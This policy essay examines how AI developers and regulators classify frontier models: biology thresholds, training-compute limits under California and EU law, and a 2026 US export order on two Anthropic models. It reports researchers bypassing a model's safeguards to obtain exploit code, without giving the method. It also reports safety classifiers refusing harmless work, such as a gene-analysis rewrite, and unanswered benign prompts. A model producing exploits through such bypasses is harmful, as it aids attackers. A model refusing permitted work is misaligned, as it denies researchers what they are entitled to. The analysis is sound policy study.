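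In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the evidence, which came from two 16-hour exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths. Across both, 27 of the 32 participants believed they could not have completed the task in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

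Mowshowitz agreed with the rating but wanted to know what result would have changed it. Anthropic had set cutoffs for its automated tests, but it does not seem to have set one for the expert evidence that decided the rating. An outsider therefore cannot check whether 15 days was well below the threshold or close to it.

### Google's early warning

Google DeepMind has a category between safe and dangerous. Its framework sets critical capability levels, and its early-warning tests use a lower alert level that a model should reach first. In the August 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Google reported that the model had enough technical knowledge to reach the alert level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google needed further evaluation to determine whether the model had also reached the critical level.

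Google and Anthropic faced much the same uncertainty, but Google's label describes it better. Anthropic's "treated as CB-1" could mean that a model is almost certainly dangerous or only that the company can't rule out danger. The risk of using an alert level is that a model can stay there indefinitely if nobody finishes the follow-up tests.

### Would developers rate up if it delayed a release?

Anthropic has consistently resolved doubt about the lower threshold by rating up, but it has resolved doubt about the higher one by keeping the lower rating. In November 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 concluded that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, although such levels were becoming harder to rule out. In June 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 kept the lower rating, even though it described the CB-2 judgement as much less clear than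 for earlier models and judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

On 28 May, 12 days before it released Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that it had reworded CB-2, and called the change a clarification. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' terms, reports that the earlier description focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new one requires the model to stand in for world-leading specialists. A model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers could plausibly have met the older description.

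Anthropic changed the definition at an awkward time, as FLIR did with its pricing. A company that expected a higher rating to be expensive would have had a motive to narrow the definition. But Anthropic published the change, and the new wording is arguably easier to apply. The weaknesses that experts found are also a reason to think the models don't meet the new definition.

Anthropic was also more cautious about safeguards than about the rating. It put wider biology restrictions on Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 than on weaker models that it also treated as CB-1, such as Opus 5. These restrictions made the models less useful to some users. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Rob Patro (2026) describes asking Fable to rewrite his widely used gene-analysis program in another programming language. The classifier immediately rejected the request as unsafe and offered him an older model. *Anthropic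 loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the blocks by about 85 percent to reduce such false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. That suggests most of the blocked requests had posed little danger.

SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests with 542 biology prompts, some harmless and some hazardous. One Anthropic model answered only about 37 percent of the harmless prompts until early November, when it began answering 57 percent, still leaving about 43 percent unanswered. Much of this burden falls on researchers, so C in the decision rule should include their lost work as well as the company's computing bill.

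Anthropic could still release its models under the restrictions, selling Fable to everyone and offering Mythos to vetted organisations. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 contains no estimate of how long a CB-2 rating would have delayed the release, so we cannot tell whether expected delay influenced the decision. None of these biology cases shows a developer choosing a precautionary rating that it knew would postpone a release. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra comes closest, but it became official only two days before the release.

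### Missing a sudden jump

Mowshowitz worries more that each new model looks only a little better than the last. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that keep models below CB-2, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

Anthropic's own findings partly support this. It reports in the Mythos 5.1 card that better prompting and software around the model partly fixed the faults, although the lack of ideas and knowledge remained. If outsiders found a much better method after release, a rating based on the old faults would be out of date. The wider safeguards would offer some protection on Fable, but those for Mythos users are looser.

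## Legal categories that AI developers apply to themselves

Anthropic wrote the biology thresholds it applies to its own models, and it reworded one of them 12 days before a release. A developer cannot reword a law, but several AI laws let the developer decide which legal category its product falls into. Some of these laws base the category on the amount of computation used to train a model, while the EU's rules on high-risk AI systems rely on a judgement about how much a system influences decisions about people.

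### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program calculates the correction. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case the formula counts only these "active" parameters.

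Anthropic does not publish these figures for its Claude models, so outsiders guess. Vladimir Nesov, in a LessWrong reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, described his earlier guess that the Opus 4 series had about 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per active parameter, or 78 trillion tokens total.

6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶

The developer can check such a figure against its hardware. Nesov assumed about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip can do 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice, the run takes about 88 days. The developer has logs of the chips, days and tokens, while outsiders have to infer all three from prices, speeds and construction news.

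The speed in this example is for 8-bit numbers, which the chips process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. California's law counts both kinds of operation equally, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can reach the legal threshold in about half the time on the same chips.

### What belongs in the total

According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. (Fine-tuning is extra training on selected examples, and in reinforcement learning the model practises tasks and receives scores.) A model can therefore cross the limit of 10²⁶ operations through updates. If the first run took 8 × 10²⁵ operations and each update adds 10²⁵, the third update takes the total past the limit. The developer has to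 keep a running total, just as the maker of an encryption gateway has to notice when an update makes the gateway too fast to self-classify.

It is less clear what happens when a different company does the fine-tuning. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat that company as the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third as much computation as training the original did.

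Synthetic data, meaning training text generated by another model, is harder to account for. The EU's AI Act includes the compute used to generate it in the total, while the California definition doesn't mention it. Suppose a model with a trillion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens to train a smaller model. Generating text takes only the two prediction operations per parameter for each token, so this adds up to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If training the smaller model takes another 9 × 10²⁵, its total exceeds 10²⁶ only if generating the synthetic data counts.

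Developers can also merge separately trained models, for example by averaging their parameters. Two training runs of 6 × 10²⁵ operations each fall below 10²⁶, but together they total 1.2 × 10²⁶. The Commission's guidelines cover all the computation that contributed to a model's capabilities, which favours adding the runs. California's reference to "the original training run" leaves more room to argue that only one of them counts.

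### Three uses of the same measure

The EU, California and the US export authorities have each used training compute to decide which models need attention.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | US export entry 4E091 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Main duty above it | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a transparency report; large developers also need a framework | Get a licence to export the model's weights, with exceptions |
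| Way out above it | Argue that the model poses no systemic risk | None | Publish the weights, or show that a published model is more powerful |
| Models below it | Commission can still designate them | Not covered | Not covered |
| Status | In force | In force since January 2026 | Withdrawn in May 2025 |

In the EU, a provider whose model takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the total before a large training run begins. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception because it poses no systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission decides whether the provider's evidence is good enough.

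The EU thus separates two steps that device makers and exporters usually take together. The provider does the count and makes the argument, but the Commission decides whether to accept it. This protection fails if the provider undercounts and never notifies anyone, because the Commission then needs some other reason to look at the model. If it does look, it can designate a model below the limit based on other evidence, such as test results and the number of users, and it can fine a provider that breaks the rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

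Entry 4E091 would have brought AI developers into the export classification system. BIS created it in January 2025 for model weights, the parameters that contain what a model has learned. A developer would have had to decide whether its weights fell under 4E091 before sending them abroad, as a camera maker does with 6A003. The entry exempted published weights and unpublished models less powerful than the best published one. Although the rule was numerical, developers would have had to use judgement to apply the second exemption, because it required comparing models' capabilities.

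Two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, so there is no record of how well developers would have classified their weights. When the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, it used an order aimed at those models.

### Claude models below the California limit

Outsiders can rarely check their estimates of the computation used to train a model. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. According to backslashN, Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after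 the first stage.

Nesov then revised his guess for the Opus 4 series to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each:

6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵

A careful outsider's first estimate was three times the California limit, and his second is 27 percent below it. Both are guesses about the first stage of training only. But his first estimate probably misclassified these models under the law, and he used the methods available to any regulator without access to Anthropic's records.

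Four days before the disclosure, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed federal limit of 10²⁵ operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he put leading models at roughly 10²⁷. He may have been right about the very largest, because Kaplan wrote only about "most" Claude models, but his figure was more than ten times too high for the rest.

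Anthropic volunteered the information, and none of this suggests that it miscounted, but nobody else could have supplied it. Outsiders can measure a camera's frame rate, but they cannot determine from a finished AI model how many operations went into it. California also requires no filing for a model that its developer has placed below the limit. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a developer counted correctly, counted incorrectly or did not count at all.

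### What SB 53 requires for the smaller models

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to National Law Review.

Training one model above the limit therefore brings a company under the law, but doesn't bring in its other models. If Anthropic has trained such a model, which Nesov thinks likely for Mythos and Fable, it must publish and follow a safety framework for its frontier models and publish a transparency report when it releases one. A Claude model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations is below the limit, so it needs neither a framework nor a report.

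Nesov guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below California's limit for frontier models. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with the safeguards it uses for models that might help people make biological weapons. If Nesov is right, Anthropic rated this model as potentially dangerous under its own policy while California law did not count it as a frontier model. Both classifications could be correct, just as risky medical apps could be correctly placed in Class I, the lowest-risk class, under the EU's old device directive. Readers may notice no difference, because Anthropic publishes system cards for models below the limit anyway.

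The problem will probably grow, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. A developer using those methods could build an equally capable model with about 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 applies only above 10²⁶, so the new model could fall just outside the law.

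*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (LawAI, 2025) warned that fixed numerical thresholds were particularly likely to become obsolete. A California State Assembly analysis notes that amendments narrowed SB 53 to exclude models below the compute limit. The legislature conceded in the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models behind the frontier may need further legislation.

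The state's Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires it to consider whether "frontier model" still describes models at the frontier, and to align its recommendations with any federal definition. The department can recommend that the legislature change a definition, but it can't make the change itself. It took public comments for its first review until 1 June 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *transparency in frontier ai act*. Kaplan's disclosure came six months after that deadline, too late for commenters to take it into account.

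Lowering the limit to 10²⁵ would bring back many of the missing models. It would also cover smaller companies, and Sacks argued that the cost would give the richest laboratories an advantage. His objection is fair if the duties are expensive, but weaker if companies only have to report the count.

Another option is to depend less on the 10²⁶ threshold. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends state baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout development. OpenAI has asked for a narrower change. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants SB 53 to cover frontier models still in training. If the definition of a frontier model stayed the same, this change would not affect powerful models below the threshold.

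Kaplan's post was part of a discussion about a different number, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limits based partly on it. Loss reflects better methods as well as more computation, so it would not go out of date in the same way. But Kaplan points out that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could stay within a loss limit and add dangerous abilities afterwards. Outsiders would also have to trust the developer's measurement, unless someone with access repeated it.

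Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures that include how it allocates its computing power. With those records, evaluators could recount the operations for a single model. Anthropic has not announced that the evaluators will check its position under SB 53.

### When an AI system in a sensitive area is not high-risk

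Deciding whether an AI system is high-risk under the EU AI Act requires judgment. The Act lists specific uses in sensitive areas, including recruitment, education, credit and policing, and treats those uses as high-risk by default. Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that its own system is an exception because it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example if it does not materially influence a decision.

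The provider has to rely on at least one of four conditions. A company that sells recruitment software might use them like this:

| Condition | Imaginary product | What people could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Converts CVs into one format | Whether it drops details that matter |
| Improves work a person has finished | Tidies the wording of a recruiter's assessment | Whether the new wording changes the verdict |
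| Detects patterns in past decisions | Flags scores that are unusual for that recruiter | Whether recruiters change scores without a proper review |
| Preparatory task | Translates applications | Whether a poor translation decides who gets an interview |

A system that profiles people, meaning one that uses their personal data to assess things such as their performance or behaviour, is always high-risk, so software that scores applicants on their likely performance can't use the exception. A tool that only extracts "relevant skills" from a CV is harder to classify, because choosing what is relevant may already be an assessment of the applicant.

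Lawyers can also disagree about the structure of the test. The Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk, then provides that this exemption applies where one of four specific conditions is met. A provider might conclude that a narrow procedural task is automatically exempt, while a cautious authority might still ask whether that task could do serious harm.

A provider that uses the exception must write down its assessment before it sells the system and give it to a national authority on request. It must also register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing this registration in the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that took effect in July 2026, but Parliament and the member states kept the requirement. The Omnibus postponed the rules for the listed areas until 2 December 2027, so no provider has yet had to defend its use of the exception.

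Keeping the registration matters because the database should list the systems whose providers claimed an exception. No such list exists for EAR99 products. An authority could draw a random sample from the database and check the providers' reasoning, though this check would miss providers that never realised their software was in a listed area.

### Penalties for claiming the exception wrongly

If a national authority has good reason to think that an exempted system is high-risk, it can evaluate the system and order the provider to comply, and a provider that doesn't comply in time faces a fine. Under the Act, a provider can also be fined for misclassifying its system to avoid the rules. The general maximum fine for breaking a provider's duties is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, it is whichever is lower. The maximum for misleading an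 authority is €7.5 million or 1 percent of turnover.

The Act therefore treats an honest mistake more leniently than strategic under-classification, while BIS can penalise an unlicensed shipment regardless of what the exporter believed. The Act's leniency seems reasonable for such a loose test, but it means an authority may have to prove why the provider chose the lower category. The obvious evidence is the provider's written assessment, though a provider with a good lawyer will have written it expecting the authority to read it.

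### How often the category is unclear

The best-known figures come from appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI. In 2023 it tried to classify 106 AI systems used in business under the draft EU AI Act. It judged 18 percent to be high-risk and 42 percent low-risk, and found about 1 percent prohibited. It could not clearly classify the remaining 40 percent.

The useful result is the range for the high-risk share, which runs from 18 percent if none of the unclear systems were high-risk to 58 percent if all of them were. The 40 percent of systems that were unclear is not an error rate, because no company had classified them wrongly and no court had supplied the right answers. The collection was also not a random sample of European AI, and an organisation that works with companies may be more alert to the uncertainty they complain about.

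*Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, by Marc Hauer and colleagues, reported a related result the same year. Working with experts in computer science and law, they classified AI products and projects from a German database under the 2021 draft. They found that about 30 percent would be regulated, but that it was often unclear whether particular provisions applied. Two teams had the same difficulty with different collections, which makes it less likely that appliedAI just picked awkward examples.

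Both studies used drafts of the Act, and the final Article 6(3) could have made classification easier or harder. Its four conditions give providers specific criteria to cite, which should settle some simple cases, but they also raise new questions about what counts as "preparatory" or "narrow". The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by February 2026, and the Commission missed that deadline.

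No newer study seems to have asked several people to classify the same systems independently under the final text and measured how often they agreed. It would not be an expensive experiment, though the result would need care. Suppose two lawyers each call 20 percent of systems high-risk, entirely at random. They would still agree on 68 percent of them:

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68

An agreement rate of 75 percent would therefore be much less impressive than it sounds. If trained lawyers with full descriptions agreed no more often than that, an authority would struggle to show that a provider who chose the lower category had misclassified its system, let alone done so on purpose.

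## The 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. No published rule had specified what would make a model too dangerous to release. Officials rarely override a frontier developer's judgement so openly, and the case raises the question of whether they judge better than firms do.

### From preview to shutdown

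The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would decide the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials also had to design a voluntary review in which developers could ask whether a model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence.

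Before the review existed, Anthropic gave the government a preview of its new model and worked with officials to reduce the risks, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Freifeld, writing for Reuters, quotes a person close to the company as saying that the government had approved the release.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), on 9 June the company released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

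On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

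On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported bypass more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to models, quick warnings about serious bypasses and computing power for joint research.

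### A licence requirement for one firm

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for exports that previously didn't need one. In 2020, BIS sent Applied Materials such a letter about its Chinese customer SMIC.

| | Control-list entry | "Is informed" letter |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Every exporter of a matching product | The firm that receives the letter |
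| Who decides what is covered | The exporter first, using published specifications | BIS, which names the product or transaction |
| When the duty starts | On a date in a published rule | Immediately |
| Who can read it | Anyone | Usually only the firm |

A firm that receives a letter has nothing to classify, so it can't misclassify its product, but it also can't find out beforehand that the product will need a licence. BIS had no list entry to use instead because it had withdrawn 4E091, its entry for model weights, in 2025.

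Earlier letters mostly concerned chips and chipmaking equipment for particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but the order restricted foreign nationals from every country.

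Using a model may not count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is an export only if the firm "releases" the technology. A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could argue that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on a huge number of Fable's answers, so access gradually gives the technology away. The essay replies that sharing a finished program does not count as releasing its source code, although a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the code from the program.

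In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the legal basis more plausible. An answer that helps someone build a tool for cyberattacks might be controlled technology. That would justify blocking such answers, but a ban on all foreign access also requires evidence that Anthropic's filters don't work. Rozenshtein adds that in January the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many members doubted the existing law covered it.

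### What the government was worried about

Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He did not explain what had convinced him.

Anthropic traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. The researchers bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

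Rozenshtein summarises the government's account, as given by David Sacks, the former White House adviser. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and that the company refused. He described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and the order as a reluctant last resort.

Anthropic answered that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. It reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Anyone with Amazon's report could check this, but the only published results are Anthropic's own. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter, which shows that its position was respectable but doesn't replace independent tests.

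The two sides disagreed mainly about whether the safeguards in Fable 5 kept the dangerous abilities out of reach. They mostly agreed about the underlying model. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it had not rated a dangerous model as harmless, as an exporter does when it classifies a controlled laser as EAR99. Fable 5 is more like the slow version of a thermal camera, which somebody might later speed up.

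The bypass does not explain why Commerce restricted Mythos 5 too, since that model had fewer safeguards to get past. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would explain the restriction, but the report has a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

Some observers suspected that the export order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that a federal judge struck down that label in August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026)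 calls the government's record in that case "slim". But the case concerned a different department's decision, so it is weak evidence about Commerce's motives.

### The case for acting quickly

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The best argument for his side is that if a hostile government had learned to use Fable 5 for attacks, a licence rule published months later would have come too late. Anthropic also accepts that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, provided they follow a transparent process set out in law.

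The order may also have worked. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter in which Lutnick linked the partial permission to the company's work on the risks. But an unnecessary order could have had the same result, because a company whose best products are switched off will agree to many demands. Anthropic writes that government testers considered even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. Those safeguards could still have had a gap, but the testers' assessment makes a worldwide shutdown harder to justify.

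Critics objected most to the missing criterion. In a letter dated 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same ability, whether Commerce had judged those models by the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. Any firm trying to classify its own product would need the same information.

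Hoefer describes two standards Commerce might have applied. Under an incremental-risk standard, officials restrict a model only if it adds substantially to what attackers can already get elsewhere. Under a capability standard, they restrict any model with a dangerous ability, however common that ability is. Anthropic's defence works only under the incremental-risk standard. Hoefer sees a serious argument for the capability standard, because nobody can take back an ability that has already spread, but that standard could cover nearly every frontier model.

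The four members also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the law requires for emerging technologies. Kessler testified that there had been no interagency review and that such letters don't need one. His testimony doesn't fully answer the question, because Commerce had also relied on a provision about emerging technology.

Even if officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, they gave it at most three days' notice, because the order came no more than three days after the model's public release.

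The shutdown hurt people who had no part in the dispute. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June over its lost access. CEPA (2026), a think tank, argues that the order harmed cyber defenders and angered Europeans. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad, although a ban on foreign nationals would spare those who have become citizens or permanent residents. They also present a Chinese laboratory's release of an open model the next day as a response to the order. The marketing may have been a response, but the model was very likely in development before the order.

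### A threshold that firms cannot read

Officials finished the voluntary review framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. The administration had still not released the framework when Conner examined it on 13 October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), and it was still unclear which models it covered.

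Exporters check their own products against a public list, but the test for AI models is classified, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model is over the threshold. The developer still makes the first judgement by deciding whether to ask. A company that underestimates its model may never ask, just as Photonics never asked BIS about its lasers.

The review may not be fully voluntary. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the executive order's process. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only. HSF Kramer cites reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, apparently without sending a letter.

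No court seems to have ruled on the June order. Legion asked a judge to vacate it, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the judge with nothing to decide. Anthropic has begun drafting a severity scale for safeguard bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. The first criterion amounts to the incremental-risk standard that Anthropic relied on in June, so the company is helping to write the test officials might use to judge its next model.

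### Do officials classify better than firms?

The best evidence on official classification is more than two decades old. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Commerce Department answered firms that asked for a classification. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) covers 12,457 requests that Commerce completed in fiscal years 1998 to 2001.

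Commerce was supposed to consult the State and Defense Departments about products with military origins, because some belonged on State's stricter munitions list. It referred 40 requests, but GAO found another 253 that appeared to meet Commerce's own criteria for referral. In several cases, Commerce had classified a product as civilian when State controlled it. One of these products could analyse data from missile test flights. An earlier mistake of this kind had led to an improper transfer of missile technology to China, which harmed national security.

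Commerce rejected the findings and denied misclassifying anything. GAO did not estimate an error rate, and it closely examined only 34 of the requests that Commerce had not shared with other agencies. Other mistakes could easily have gone unnoticed, because about two-thirds of the classifications were for products that generally needed no licence for most destinations. Defense officials caught some errors when a firm later applied for a licence, but firms would not apply for one for these products.

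A government error can also do more lasting damage than a company's own error. A senior State Department official told GAO that it might be harder to penalise a company that had followed the government's advice.

GAO also reported how often officials disagreed. When firms asked State which department controlled a product, Commerce and Defense gave conflicting advice in 35 percent of the cases where both replied. State eventually assigned 36 percent of products to Commerce. Random recommendations at that rate would still have matched 54 percent of the time:

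0.36 × 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 0.54

The two departments agreed only 65 percent of the time. Firms asked only when they were unsure, so these were hard cases, and the departments had different priorities. But firms faced the same cases, and some of the errors regulators attribute to them may come from rules that officials can't apply consistently either.

Commerce was also slow to answer classification requests, taking a median of 39 days when it had 14. Its officials partly blamed the firms, estimating that about 80 percent of requests needed extra research. Two companies told GAO that delays had made them reluctant to ask State again, so slow rulings probably lead some firms to go back to classifying items themselves.

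GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) suggests that capacity is still a problem. BIS's budget roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, but the number of posts in the part that handles licensing went from 217 to 218. At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of BIS's 585 posts were vacant, and it had no long-term staffing plan. Licence applications rose by 53 percent between 2013 and 2023 while classification requests fell by a third, so the pressure may be worse in licensing than in classification. GAO did not check whether recent classifications were correct.

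These staffing figures also show little about who can judge an AI model, because that work, Kessler testified, belongs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in another part of the Commerce Department. Hoefer doubts that the agencies know enough to judge whether a model adds much to what attackers already have, and expects them to drift towards the capability standard because it is easier to apply.

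Officials have one clear advantage in that they don't lose sales when they choose the higher category. But they may ignore the harm a shutdown does, especially to foreigners, just as a developer may undercount the harm to other people. In June the government apparently approved Fable 5 and then restricted it within days. Amazon's researchers supplied the new information in between. In GAO's 2002 report, State learned only from a competitor's complaint that Commerce had wrongly cleared a company's explosive detectors.

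## Which audits, penalties and guidance reduce classification errors

Officials misclassify products too, so giving them the decision would not alone solve the problem. If firms still classify their own products first, a government can audit their classifications, fine them for errors or give guidance that makes the right classification easier to find. Evidence for these measures is experimental if firms were randomly assigned to different treatment, and observational if it compares firms or years that may have differed in other ways. Many measures have neither kind of evidence, only a plausible argument in their favour.

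No experiment seems to have tested whether audits, penalties or guidance reduce errors in classifying exports or medical devices. The two most useful experiments come from environmental regulation, where firms also report on themselves or hire the people who report on them.

### Gujarat: who picks the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly pollution audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, as a European device maker does with a notified body. Auditors could lose their certificates for false reports and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about $480 for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

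Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
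- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked plants under the old system. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7 percent of readings above the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59 percent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks. The auditors were evidently inventing figures that would pass without attracting attention.

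Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported 29 percentage points more readings within the limit than the back-checks found. Under the new system this gap was 23 points, or about 80 percent, smaller. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more violations at the plants in the new one, which shows that they knew how to measure pollution properly but lacked a reason to do it under the old system.

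About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, where an accurate report was most likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference in pollution. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

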